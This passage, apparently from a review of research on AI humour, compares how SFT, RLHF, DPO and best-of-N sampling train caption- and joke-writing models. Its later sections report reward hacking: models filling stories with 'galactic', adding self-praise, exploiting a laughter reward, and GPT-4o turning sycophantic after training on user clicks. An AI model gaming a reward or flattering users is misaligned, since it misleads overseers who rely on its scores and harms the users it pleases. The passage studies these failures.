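Llama agreed with each student about as well as the students agreed with one another. This is a better result than the caption judge's, and the test used the right kind of text. But 90 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate difference between Llama and a human rater, and the three students may not vote like the general public because they had all studied or worked on humour and language technology.

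The test doesn't show whether the theory helped. Ajayi and Mitra compared Llama's verdicts with people's when the prompt had it label mechanisms, but not when the prompt simply told it to pick the funnier joke. Llama's verdicts might have matched the students' just as well without the labels. Running both prompts on the same pairs, preferably several hundred, would show which gives verdicts closer to people's.

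The labels may have little effect on the model's choice. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so if it names the winner before it writes the labels, which is the order in which Ajayi and Mitra list them, the labels can't affect the choice. They may only be a plausible justification of it. The list of mechanisms in the prompt and the short reason could still have an effect, since both come before the choice.

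The caption studies offer indirect evidence that analysing a joke helps a little in judging it. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on people's choices raised the judge's accuracy by about twelve points, and good explanations added about three more. A list of mechanisms can help a judge distinguish a joke that uses wordplay from one that uses absurdity, but predicting which joke an audience prefers still requires evidence about that audience.

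Even if Llama is as good as one more student, it can't replace a large panel. Running Llama 25 times would mostly repeat the same errors, particularly at the nearly fixed settings Ajayi and Mitra used, so a majority vote would correct few of them. Adding Qwen would help less than adding another person, because the two models agree with each other more than the students do.

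## Can caption ratings show which alignment method works best?

The contest's ratings can be used to train models to write captions, as well as to test judges. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues trained copies of one small language model on the ratings in different ways, and had GPT-4-class models judge the captions. The copy trained with DPO did best on five of eight measures, while the copy trained with RLHF did little better than the original model. The models are long out of date, but the experiment shows how hard it is to use caption ratings to tell which training method works best.

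### From ratings to pairs

RLHF and DPO learn from pairs of captions for the same cartoon, one better than the other. Take the map caption for the alien cartoon, "Oh sure, now you look at a map", and its spoiled version, which ends in "mop". Suppose the map caption averages 1.80 after 821 ratings and the mop caption 1.15 after 85. (These ratings are invented.)

Zhang and colleagues used a pair only if the two averages were at least three combined standard deviations apart:

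average(map) − average(mop) ≥ 3 × √(SE(map)² + SE(mop)²)

SE is the standard error, the standard deviation of an average. The rule wouldn't work with the standard deviation of individual ratings, which is about 0.6. The captions' averages would then have to differ by about 2.5 points, but on a scale from 1 to 3 they can't differ by more than 2. *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (Lange, 2026), a master's thesis on the same contest, uses a looser version of the rule, also with standard errors.

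In the example, the standard errors are about 0.02 and 0.065, so the averages must differ by at least 0.21 for the pair to qualify. They differ by 0.65, so it does. Two captions averaging 1.10 and 1.15 after 85 ratings each would not qualify.

If two captions were equally funny, luck alone would put the first far enough ahead to be labelled funnier only about once in 740 times. The labels are therefore very clean, but the model sees few close comparisons in training. The 267 training cartoons supplied 1,000 pairs each, or about 267,000 in total.

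### What each method does with the pair

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) uses only the better caption. If we treat each word as one step in the writing, the probability of the map caption is the product of eight probabilities, one for each word given the cartoon's description and the words before it. Training reduces a number called the loss:

loss = −ln(probability of the map caption)

This makes the caption's words more probable, including the seven it shares with the mop caption. Suppose the model follows "Oh sure, now you look at a" with "mop" 1% of the time. If training doubles the probability of the first seven words and cuts "mop" to 0.8%, the mop caption becomes 60% more likely. The SFT loss doesn't penalize this, because it never includes the worse caption.

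*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) has two stages. The developer first trains a reward model, which gives each caption a number *r*. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two rewards into a chance that people prefer the map caption:

chance = σ(*r*(map) − *r*(mop)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*x*)

loss = −ln(chance)

If the rewards are 0.5 and 0.2, the chance is 57% and the loss is 0.55. Widening the gap to 2 raises the chance to 88% and cuts the loss to 0.13.

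In the second stage, the caption writer produces new captions, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so the aim is to maximise

reward − β × ln(probability now ÷ probability before)

where a larger β keeps the writer closer to where it started. Zhang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each step can change the model. During this stage the model may write "Oh sure, now you look at a menu", which no reader has ever rated. Whether that caption becomes more likely depends entirely on the reward model.

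*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. If RLHF's second stage worked perfectly, each caption's new probability would be proportional to its old probability times *e*^(reward ÷ β). Solving for the reward gives

reward = β × ln(probability now ÷ probability before) + a constant

The constant is the same for all captions for one cartoon, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Putting this reward into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

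loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(now ÷ before) for map − ln(now ÷ before) for mop])

The first seven words also cancel because both captions contain them, so only the last word affects the loss for this pair. Suppose training raises the probability of "map" from 50% to 60% and cuts that of "mop" from 1% to 0.2%. The bracket is then ln 1.2 − ln 0.2 = 1.79, and if β is 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.61. Most pairs of captions share few words, so DPO usually affects the whole caption.

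In *best-of-N sampling*, the model generates many captions, a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the best. The model itself doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues kept ten captions out of 50. If the reward model were perfect and caption quality followed a bell curve, those ten would average about 1.4 standard deviations above the model's mean. But selection can't produce a caption as good as the map caption if the model never generates one. A developer could also apply best-of-N to an SFT or DPO model, so it isn't really a rival to those methods.

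### The 2024 results

The model was Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. Each version wrote ten captions for each of 91 cartoons that Zhang and colleagues had kept out of the training data. GPT-4 Turbo read a description of the cartoon and judged the groups of ten captions overall. GPT-4o saw the cartoon itself and compared the best caption from each group. The table shows how often each version won against the human top ten and ten captions from the middle of the ranking.

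| Version | Overall, top ten | Overall, median | Best pick, top ten | Best pick, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot (prompt only) | 4.95% | 25.82% | 1.65% | 12.64% |
| Best-of-N | 6.59% | 35.71% | 1.65% | 10.44% |
| SFT | 3.85% | 14.29% | 0.55% | 8.24% |
| RLHF | 8.79% | 24.73% | 2.20% | 13.19% |
| DPO | 9.34% | 31.32% | 10.44% | 30.22% |

None of the versions wrote very good captions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model with no caption training, won 33.5% of overall comparisons against the top ten entries and 76.9% against the median entries. The choice of model evidently mattered far more than the choice of alignment method.

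For the alien cartoon, the zero-shot version wrote "When your GPS leads you to the wrong galaxy." Best-of-N chose a riddle about aliens invading a mall, with the answer "A takeover by outer space retailers!" In the DPO version's caption, the speaker had thought nobody else could pronounce "H&M", which at least sounds like something a character in a cartoon might say.

DPO also made the captions more varied. The table gives a score for how much the ten captions for a cartoon differ in meaning.

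| Source | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.487 |
| Zero-shot | 0.535 |
| SFT | 0.581 |
| RLHF | 0.599 |
| DPO | 0.708 |
| Human top ten | 0.745 |

Variety may help explain DPO's best-pick results, although it doesn't guarantee quality, since ten random sentences would also be varied. A model that writes ten different jokes has more chances to produce a funny one than a model that writes the same joke ten ways, whose best caption will be about as good as the rest. With Best-of-N, the reward model apparently kept selecting the same kind of caption, which raised the overall win rate but didn't improve the best caption.

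Zhang and colleagues suggest that DPO's captions were varied because the training data had many human captions for each cartoon. This can't be the whole explanation, because SFT also used many captions per cartoon and increased variety much less. DPO's use of the worse captions may explain the difference, perhaps because it made the formulas the model used most less likely.

### Four cartoons or sixteen?

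DPO nearly doubled the zero-shot version's overall win rate against the top ten, from 4.95% to 9.34%, but the difference is only about four cartoons in 91. The next table gives rough 95% intervals for several of the gaps, counting each cartoon as one observation.

| Comparison | Measure | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO minus zero-shot | Overall, top ten | 4.4 | −3 to 12 |
| Best-of-N minus zero-shot | Overall, median | 9.9 | −3 to 23 |
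| SFT minus zero-shot | Overall, median | −11.5 | −23 to 0 |
| DPO minus zero-shot | Best pick, median | 17.6 | 6 to 29 |
| DPO minus RLHF | Best pick, median | 17.0 | 5 to 29 |

Chance could easily explain the first two gaps and just about explain the third. DPO's best-pick lead over the zero-shot version, about 16 cartoons, is much harder to attribute to chance. DPO also led on best pick against the other two groups of human captions, but these results aren't independent evidence because they use the same DPO captions and the same judge. A cartoon-by-cartoon analysis would be more precise, since some cartoons are harder for every version.

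The intervals also don't account for the luck involved in choosing which versions to report. Zhang and colleagues tried various settings and kept the version of each model that did best with the GPT judges. If six versions all had a true win rate of 20%, the best of them would typically score about 25% on 91 cartoons. If the final test used the same cartoons as the selection, every reported figure is somewhat too high, and trying more versions of a method inflates its figure more.

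So the DPO copy's best captions probably did appeal more to GPT-4o. To conclude that DPO is the better method, we'd also have to rule out several other differences:

- The versions used different prompts. The zero-shot model got detailed advice on how to write a funny caption, while RLHF and DPO got only a description of the cartoon.
- RLHF started from the ordinary Mistral model, but DPO started from a copy that had already had SFT.
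- The comparison used only one base model. LLaVA, a model that can see pictures, had SFT but not RLHF or DPO. SFT raised its overall win rate against median entries from 13% to 17%, whereas Mistral's fell.
- People never judged any of the Mistral captions. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, and GPT-4 Turbo had greatly overrated Claude 3 Opus's captions.

The judge's errors might not affect all the versions equally. If a judge gives higher scores to polished machine prose, it will mark a model down for learning to write like a contestant, which might make SFT look worse than it is.

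### Why did RLHF do so little?

Zhang and colleagues think the reward model could rank ordinary captions but went wrong on unusual ones. Humour is very sensitive to wording, as the map and mop captions show. A reward model trained on thousands of normal captions may wrongly give a strange new one a high score, and RLHF will then train the caption model to produce more like it. DPO avoids this because it trains only on captions that people have rated.

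The best evidence for this explanation is what happened as RLHF training continued.

| Training step | Average reward | Overall wins against median entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 17.0% |
| 10 | 0.026 | 24.7% |
| 20 | 0.019 | 16.5% |
| 30 | 0.131 | 9.9% |
| 40 | 0.136 | 6.0% |
| 50 | 0.259 | 4.9% |

By step 50, the reward model's scores were at their highest and the judge's were at their lowest. The drop in the judge's scores is too large to be due to chance. The win rate at step 10 matches RLHF's in the main results, so the comparison probably used that version, which had been trained on only about 1,280 captions (128 per step).

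RLHF also looks a little better in the table. With the plain prompt that RLHF used, the untrained model won 17.0% of the time, compared with 25.8% with a better prompt. RLHF may therefore have improved the model by nearly eight points but only offset the effect of the worse prompt. With 91 cartoons, that gain could also be luck.

The claim that the reward model was good at ranking ordinary captions is the weaker part of the explanation. The model chose the better caption in 74% of pairs, but that isn't very impressive, because the pairs had passed the three-standard-error rule and so the crowd's preference was clear in nearly all of them. Best-of-N is supposed to show that the reward model can filter captions, but it improved the overall win rate by an amount that chance could explain and didn't improve the best pick at all.

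The RLHF run may also have used poor settings. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, or smaller training steps, might have stopped the decline. Or perhaps Mistral-7B wrote too few good captions for the reward to reinforce. The 2024 experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but Lange tested some of them.

### Trying harder with reinforcement learning

Lange first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on the top 10% of captions for 140 cartoons. Lange then trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several captions for a cartoon and training favours those that score above the group's average. The reward combined a model trained on the contest's ratings with a formula that favours captions that are surprising but relevant to the cartoon.

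The reinforcement learning code worked, since the reward rose by 26% when Lange replaced the humour reward with a trivial one for reaching a minimum length. But with the humour reward and small training steps, the model hardly changed, and over 70% of its captions were identical to the SFT model's. Weakening or removing the penalty for moving away from the original model didn't help, and neither did using larger groups.

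Much larger steps did change the model, but they ruined it. Some versions gave the same output for all 44 validation cartoons, in some cases only "sorry". The reward model clearly misjudged this unusual text, rating it above normal captions. Lange added examples of such nonsense to the reward model's training, but it still rated "sorry" too highly and became worse at ranking real captions.

The reward model had trouble with ordinary captions too. It was right on about 65% of test pairs, and it had learned to give lower scores to captions with an @ sign, apparently because some contestants had added their social media names to their entries. So the problem Zhang and colleagues describe seems to be real for both unusual and ordinary captions.

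Lange also asked 46 participants to rank three captions for each of 20 cartoons: one by the SFT model, one by the GRPO model and one from the top 10% of human entries. The human caption came first in 66.4% of the 920 rankings. Participants preferred the SFT caption to the GRPO caption 51.8% of the time, which is effectively a tie (p = 0.28).

The tie is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than it may seem. The GRPO model had barely moved from the SFT model, so people were comparing captions from two nearly identical models. The 920 rankings also covered only 20 pairs of captions. If people's true preference varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error from the choice of pairs alone would be about 7 points.

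The thesis also tests PPO and DPO. Neither did noticeably better, but the thesis scored them only with the reward model. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result for DPO, because Zhang and colleagues gave DPO pairs that people had ranked, whereas Lange had the model write new captions and used the automatic reward to rank them. If the reward was the problem, it would have affected DPO too.

A better reward model might change the result. Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, which was right on 82% of pairs of human captions, is an obvious one to try next. It might still give higher scores to "sorry", since nobody has shown how it scores that kind of caption.

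### Does the method matter less than the data?

*HumorGen* compares SFT and DPO on short jokes. Larger models wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, using six comic personas such as a cynic and an absurdist, and Llama 3.3-70B ranked the jokes. The SFT version is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the top ten jokes for each prompt. The DPO version was trained further on pairs of jokes, with one from the top five as the preferred joke and one from the bottom five as the rejected one.

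On 400 new prompts, the SFT and DPO versions were practically tied. Llama rated SFT at 1128 and DPO at 1124, while a second judge, Qwen 2.5-72B, rated SFT at 1132 and DPO at 1138. A third version, O-GRPO, was clearly worse, at 1071 with Llama as judge. Despite its name, O-GRPO is closer to SFT than to RLHF, because it trains on a fixed set of jokes and gives the better ones more weight. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning in which the model writes new jokes.

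The data seemed to matter much more. When the researchers fine-tuned the SFT version on 998 stand-up jokes by one comedian, its rating fell from 1084 to 653, probably because the comedian had written the jokes for the stage.

*HumorGen* concludes that preference training adds little once the SFT data are good. But a model judge had already selected those data by choosing the ten best of 24 jokes, so the SFT version had in effect learned from best-of-N. DPO could add only what the model hadn't already learned from that selection. The judge also matched the consensus of three people on 58.3% of 60 joke pairs, which isn't clearly better than chance. The tie between SFT and DPO is therefore mainly evidence about model judges' preferences.

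Poor training data may also explain why SFT did badly in 2024. Zhang and colleagues blame their training captions, which came from the top 1,000 for each cartoon and mostly weren't very funny. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, SFT on an author's complete works switched MFA readers' preference from the human excerpts to the machine's. However, Lange found that narrowing the data from the top 10% of captions to the top 1% made a model worse at predicting new captions from the contest. Stricter selection leaves fewer examples, and predicting captions isn't the same as writing funny ones, so the best cut-off is still unclear.

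### What the joke contest adds

MWAHAHA, the 2026 joke-writing contest, had what these experiments lacked: fresh prompts and many human votes. Several teams used a form of best-of-N:

- Tikhonov and Ivanov, who chose among 50 candidates with a program trained on human votes, came first in Chinese as well as English.
- Arora, Arowolo and Hoblitzell (2026), in *BAHAHA at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, describe a system that wrote up to 50 candidates in 15 styles and came second in Chinese. People helped to choose the final jokes, so the result doesn't show how well the automatic ranking worked.
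- Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues (2026), in *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, combined best-of-N with planning, self-criticism and a model judge. In Spanish the system scored 1182 against the baseline's 1140, a lead that corresponds to winning about 56% of votes between them.

Tikhonov and Ivanov argue that choosing a joke is now harder than writing one. That may be true, but the contest didn't test it, because the team didn't enter a second system that picked at random from the same candidates.

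Castro and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the teams' methods, and one team applied GRPO with its own joke-rating model as the reward. But the teams also chose different base models, prompts and data, so a GRPO system could beat a best-of-N system for reasons unrelated to GRPO. Since the organisers' simply prompted baseline tied for first place, the contest gives no clear sign that any alignment method helped much.

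A score can also improve without the jokes getting funnier. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) reports training for humour in everyday conversations between two models, without live human judges. Across 1,000 paired sessions, the overall score rose by 0.09, far more than chance would explain. But the part that measured whether the audience liked the humour rose by only 0.0092, short of the researchers' preset target of 0.015. Most of the gain must have come from elsewhere, such as the drop in sessions scoring zero from 184 to 110.

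### A test that could separate the methods

A better experiment would change one thing at a time. Every version would start from the same SFT model, use the same prompt and write the same number of captions. The researchers would try the same number of settings for each method, choose among them with one set of cartoons, and use another set for the final test.

To find out whether the reward model is to blame, they could train DPO on several kinds of pairs and compare the results with RLHF:

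| Version | Who writes the training captions? | Who decides which is better? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, contest pairs | Contestants | People |
| DPO, relabelled pairs | Contestants | Reward model |
| DPO, new pairs | The model | People |
| DPO, relabelled new pairs | The model | Reward model |
| RLHF | The model | Reward model |

If Zhang and colleagues are right, using the reward model instead of people to rate captions should make the results slightly worse when contestants wrote the captions and much worse when the model did. PPO is probably part of the problem if RLHF does much worse than DPO with the same captions and reward model, but probably not if both do equally badly.

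The test cartoons should be new, so that neither the writers nor the raters have seen the published captions. The contest provides only about 50 a year, but the researchers could commission more or borrow drawings that the magazine hasn't used. For each cartoon, raters would see one caption from each of two versions, in random order and without knowing their source. Comparing the versions directly is better than comparing each with the human top ten, because neither will beat the top ten often, which can make a real difference between them hard to see.

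Suppose a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a version that people prefer 55% of the time. The number of cartoons needed depends on how many people judge each pair. The table again assumes that true preferences vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

| Votes per pair | Cartoons needed | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 784 |
| 5 | 214 | 1,070 |
| 20 | 107 | 2,140 |
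| 100 | 78 | 7,800 |

With 91 cartoons, even 20 votes per pair would be slightly too few. Five votes on each of 214 cartoons seems a reasonable compromise if cartoons are harder to find than raters. A separate test could ask raters to pick the best of each version's ten captions, since DPO's advantage in 2024 was mostly in the best captions.

Comparing caption ratings for two trained models would show which model people prefer, but not which alignment method works better in general. To test that, researchers need to try both methods on several base models. Suppose DPO beats RLHF by five points on average, but its lead varies between base models with a standard deviation of six points. Detecting the average lead reliably would take around 14 base models. With only four, the lead would have to be about 12 or 13 points to be detected as reliably. Researchers should also repeat some training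 runs with the same base model to see how much the results vary by chance.

The human votes would be fairly cheap. Comparing all five original versions of each of 14 base models with one another, with 1,070 votes per comparison, takes about 150,000 votes. That is about $10,000 at 20 seconds a vote and the $12 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid their raters. The 42 training runs for SFT, RLHF and DPO would take longer. Zhang and colleagues report two to four days per run on an A100, a common AI training chip at the time, so the runs would take between 84 and 168 machine-days. Trying a second setting would add to that.

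## What happens when models are built to win votes?

A score that predicts people's votes can stop predicting them once a developer trains a model to raise it. This seems to have happened in the 2024 caption experiment. As RLHF continued, the captions scored higher with the reward model but did worse with the judge. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, or *reward hacking* when the model has found a trick that earns reward without improving the work.

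### Better at first, then worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimised against a reward model. Doing this with people would have taken a huge number of votes, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true ones. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary requests, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models. The true score rose at first and later fell, although the score from the smaller reward model kept rising.

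For best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of *N* answers, the results fitted this curve:

true score = *d* × (α − β × *d*), where *d* = √(ln *N* − (*N* − 1) ÷ *N*)

The distance *d* measures how far selection moves the output from what the model usually writes. α is the rate of improvement at the start, and β is how quickly the reward model's mistakes eat into it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score changes like this:

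| Answers to choose from (*N*) | Distance (*d*) | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A developer using this reward model should stop at about 150 answers. The highest-scoring answer out of 60,000 would be worse than the highest-scoring out of ten. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, but its formula has ln *d* in place of the *d* inside the brackets.

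Ordinary random errors can't explain the fall. Suppose a reward is an answer's true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 4 points above average will then be about 2 points better than average, and one that scores 8 above will be about 4 better. Quality rises only half as much as the reward, but it still rises. For quality to fall, the reward model must make some other kind of mistake, such as greatly overrating one unusual type of answer. Lange's reward model did this when it scored "sorry" above normal captions.

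Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data helped. They also found that a penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. So a stronger penalty might have prevented the decline in the caption experiment without producing anything better than the model at step 10.

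DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the true score and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline. DPO's good results on captions therefore apply only to the amount of training it received, and more training might have made the captions worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the decline depends on the number of human preferences, so nobody can work out the right amount of training from the 2022 curve.

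### Everything becomes galactic

Over-optimisation is easier to recognise in the stories themselves than in their scores. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a Qwen model to write short stories, using a reward model that had learned from people's preferences between stories. The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the score on EQ-Bench, a separate creative-writing test, peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

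The model's private reasoning changed too, although the reward model never scored it. The share of reasoning traces that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum where the prompts came from, grew from 1% to 59%.

Baldo and colleagues counter such habits during training. Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 recent outputs, looks for patterns that the reward model seems to encourage, and may add one penalty to a list. A third model then checks each new story against the list. With the penalties, the story writer peaked at 62.1 on EQ-Bench and finished at 60.5, even though the reward model gave it lower scores. A model also assigns the EQ-Bench scores, so they don't show that readers would prefer the stories.

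Correcting the reward model was less successful. In a parallel experiment on counselling, Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to train the reward model to score certain tricks lower. The counselling model still learned to exploit the reward model, mostly with different tricks. The old and new reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs (78.5% and 78.6%), so high accuracy on such pairs doesn't guarantee that a reward model is safe to train against.

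Other tricks are cruder. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), one model trained with an ordinary reward model learned to add explanations and praise of its own writing, which took up 22% of its average response. *Comedic Fool's Gold* describes rewarding conversational humour by how likely a simulated listener is to laugh. Adding "Haha!" to a reply typically multiplied the predicted chance of laughter by nearly 600, because laughter in a conversation makes more laughter likely. The researchers deleted the laughter before scoring, but "xD" and a few emoji still raised the score. They had added these cues themselves, and they found no sign that the trained model used the ones they had missed.

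A flawed reward model can still be useful. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) reports that a reward model matched human judgements of creativity only 68% of the time but still helped train a story-writing model that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on overall quality. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' curve, which rises before it falls.

### How to win a leaderboard with 27 equal models

Developers can also optimise directly for human votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score gets a higher rating even if all the variants are equally good.

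Suppose each variant would win half its votes in the long run. With 1,000 votes, chance typically moves its rating by about 11 points up or down, and with 3,000 votes by about 6. The table shows how far above its true rating the luckiest variant would be on average.

| Equal variants tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
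| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

A gain of 22 points would have been more than enough to move from fourth to first on Arena's creative-writing board in November 2026.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can discard the lower score can exploit ordinary noise.

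The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, though they report about 100 points for ten in their summary. Arena estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 in the table, and says that Singh and colleagues chose the spread between variants arbitrarily. Luck alone would produce a gain of 50 points from 20 variants only if each had about 170 votes, so most of the simulated gain must come from assuming that some variants are better than others.

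Arena argues that helping a developer find a better model is good, and often it is. But picking the most popular of 27 models is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models instead of captions. It favours whatever pleases Arena's voters, including things the developer may not want, and collecting more votes removes the luck from the selection without removing this bias.

Singh and colleagues also disagreed with Arena about access to private testing. They found no private tests by academic labs. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the board. Arena said that any developer could test as many variants as Arena had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine.

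In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Under its April 2026 rules, Arena now marks the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as preliminary until there are enough new votes. New votes shrink the advantage a model gained by luck. If the winner of 50 tests has 3,000 old votes and gets 3,000 new ones, that expected advantage falls from 14 points to 7, and it would vanish if only the new votes counted. Developers can still test several variants and see the results in private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score.

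### The Llama 4 that voters met

Meta's Llama 4 entry raised a different problem, because the model on the leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", wasn't the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of its head-to-head results and added the public version to the board.

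The experimental version of Llama 4 gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). AiNews reports that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta said that it experiments with all kinds of variants and that the experimental one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The rules did not specifically forbid customised models.

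People who voted for the experimental version were probably sincere and may have enjoyed talking to it. The mistake was to treat its rating as evidence about a different model. Arena's style control might have removed some of the advantage of length and formatting, but users couldn't have learned from it that they were downloading a different model. Under the 2026 rules, a developer that releases a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical.

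### When users' approval made a chatbot worse

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version was *sycophantic*: it tried too hard to please. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering people, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

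OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an invented example, a flattering reply might score 2 points lower than an honest one on the main reward but 3 points higher on user feedback, so it would come out 1 point ahead when the two scores are added.

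| Weight of main reward | Weight of user feedback | Net reward for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | −1.0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.0 |
| 50% | 50% | +0.5 |

Neither reward has changed, but training now favours flattery. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The company also changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the clicks.

Asking more users might not have helped. In a trial before the launch, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched it because of the users' response. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

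This case concerned chat rather than creative writing, so it is no evidence that voting on cartoon captions makes a model flatter anyone. A caption isn't addressed to the voter, and it has served its purpose if the voter enjoys it. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit their job can enjoy the answer and still be worse off for following it. The nearest equivalent in creative writing is asking a chatbot for its opinion of your own poem.

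### The same joke for everybody

A vote on one joke doesn't show how often the model repeats it. Suppose model A gives everyone the same joke, which beats a typical rival's jokes 60% of the time, while model B produces a hundred different jokes that win 55% of the time on average. A will rank higher, although anyone who asks it for a second joke will get the same one. This is plausible, given how often ChatGPT repeated itself in the 2023 experiment.

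Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for repetition in 25 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

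How much a similarity of 0.8 shows depends on what it is compared with. Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be much closer than that. They found that even answers with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs were above 0.8. About 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request were above 0.8, so some convergence remains, but less than the original comparison suggested. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues say that the unrelated answers are only a reference for the scale.

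Counting ideas is often clearer. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Answers about time were among the least varied across their twelve topics. People might also say "river" very often, but neither study has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

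One number isn't enough to measure the variety of ideas. The *effective number of ideas* is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same variety. It equals *e* raised to the sum of −*p* × ln *p* over all the ideas, where *p* is each idea's share of the answers. The table shows it for invented sets of ten captions for the alien cartoon. The average similarities in the table are based on assumed values of 0.9 for two captions with the same idea and 0.7 for two with different ideas.

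| Ten captions | Share of the commonest idea | Effective number of ideas | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All about maps | 100% | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Eight about maps, one about shoes, one about food | 80% | 1.9 | 0.82 |
| Five about maps, five about food | 50% | 2.0 | 0.79 |
| Ten different ideas | 10% | 10.0 | 0.70 |

The second and third sets have almost the same effective number of ideas, but a reader would find the second more repetitive, so it helps to report the share of the most common idea as well. Average similarity covers a narrow range here, and even a set with no repeated ideas scores 0.70. One minus this average is Rao's quadratic entropy, a measure of variety. Another measure, *effective rank*, estimates the number of independent directions in which meanings differ.

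Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ten captions for a cartoon were less varied in meaning than the contest's top ten human captions, which came from different people. One person asked for ten captions might also repeat themselves, but the variety of many writers is the right standard if a single model writes for millions of people, because it then replaces many writers.

Training on preferences doesn't always make outputs more alike. In the 2024 experiment, DPO made the captions more varied. Prompts can help too. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to be a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. They didn't test whether the metaphors were good, and more varied answers aren't necessarily better.

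### Jokes at somebody's expense

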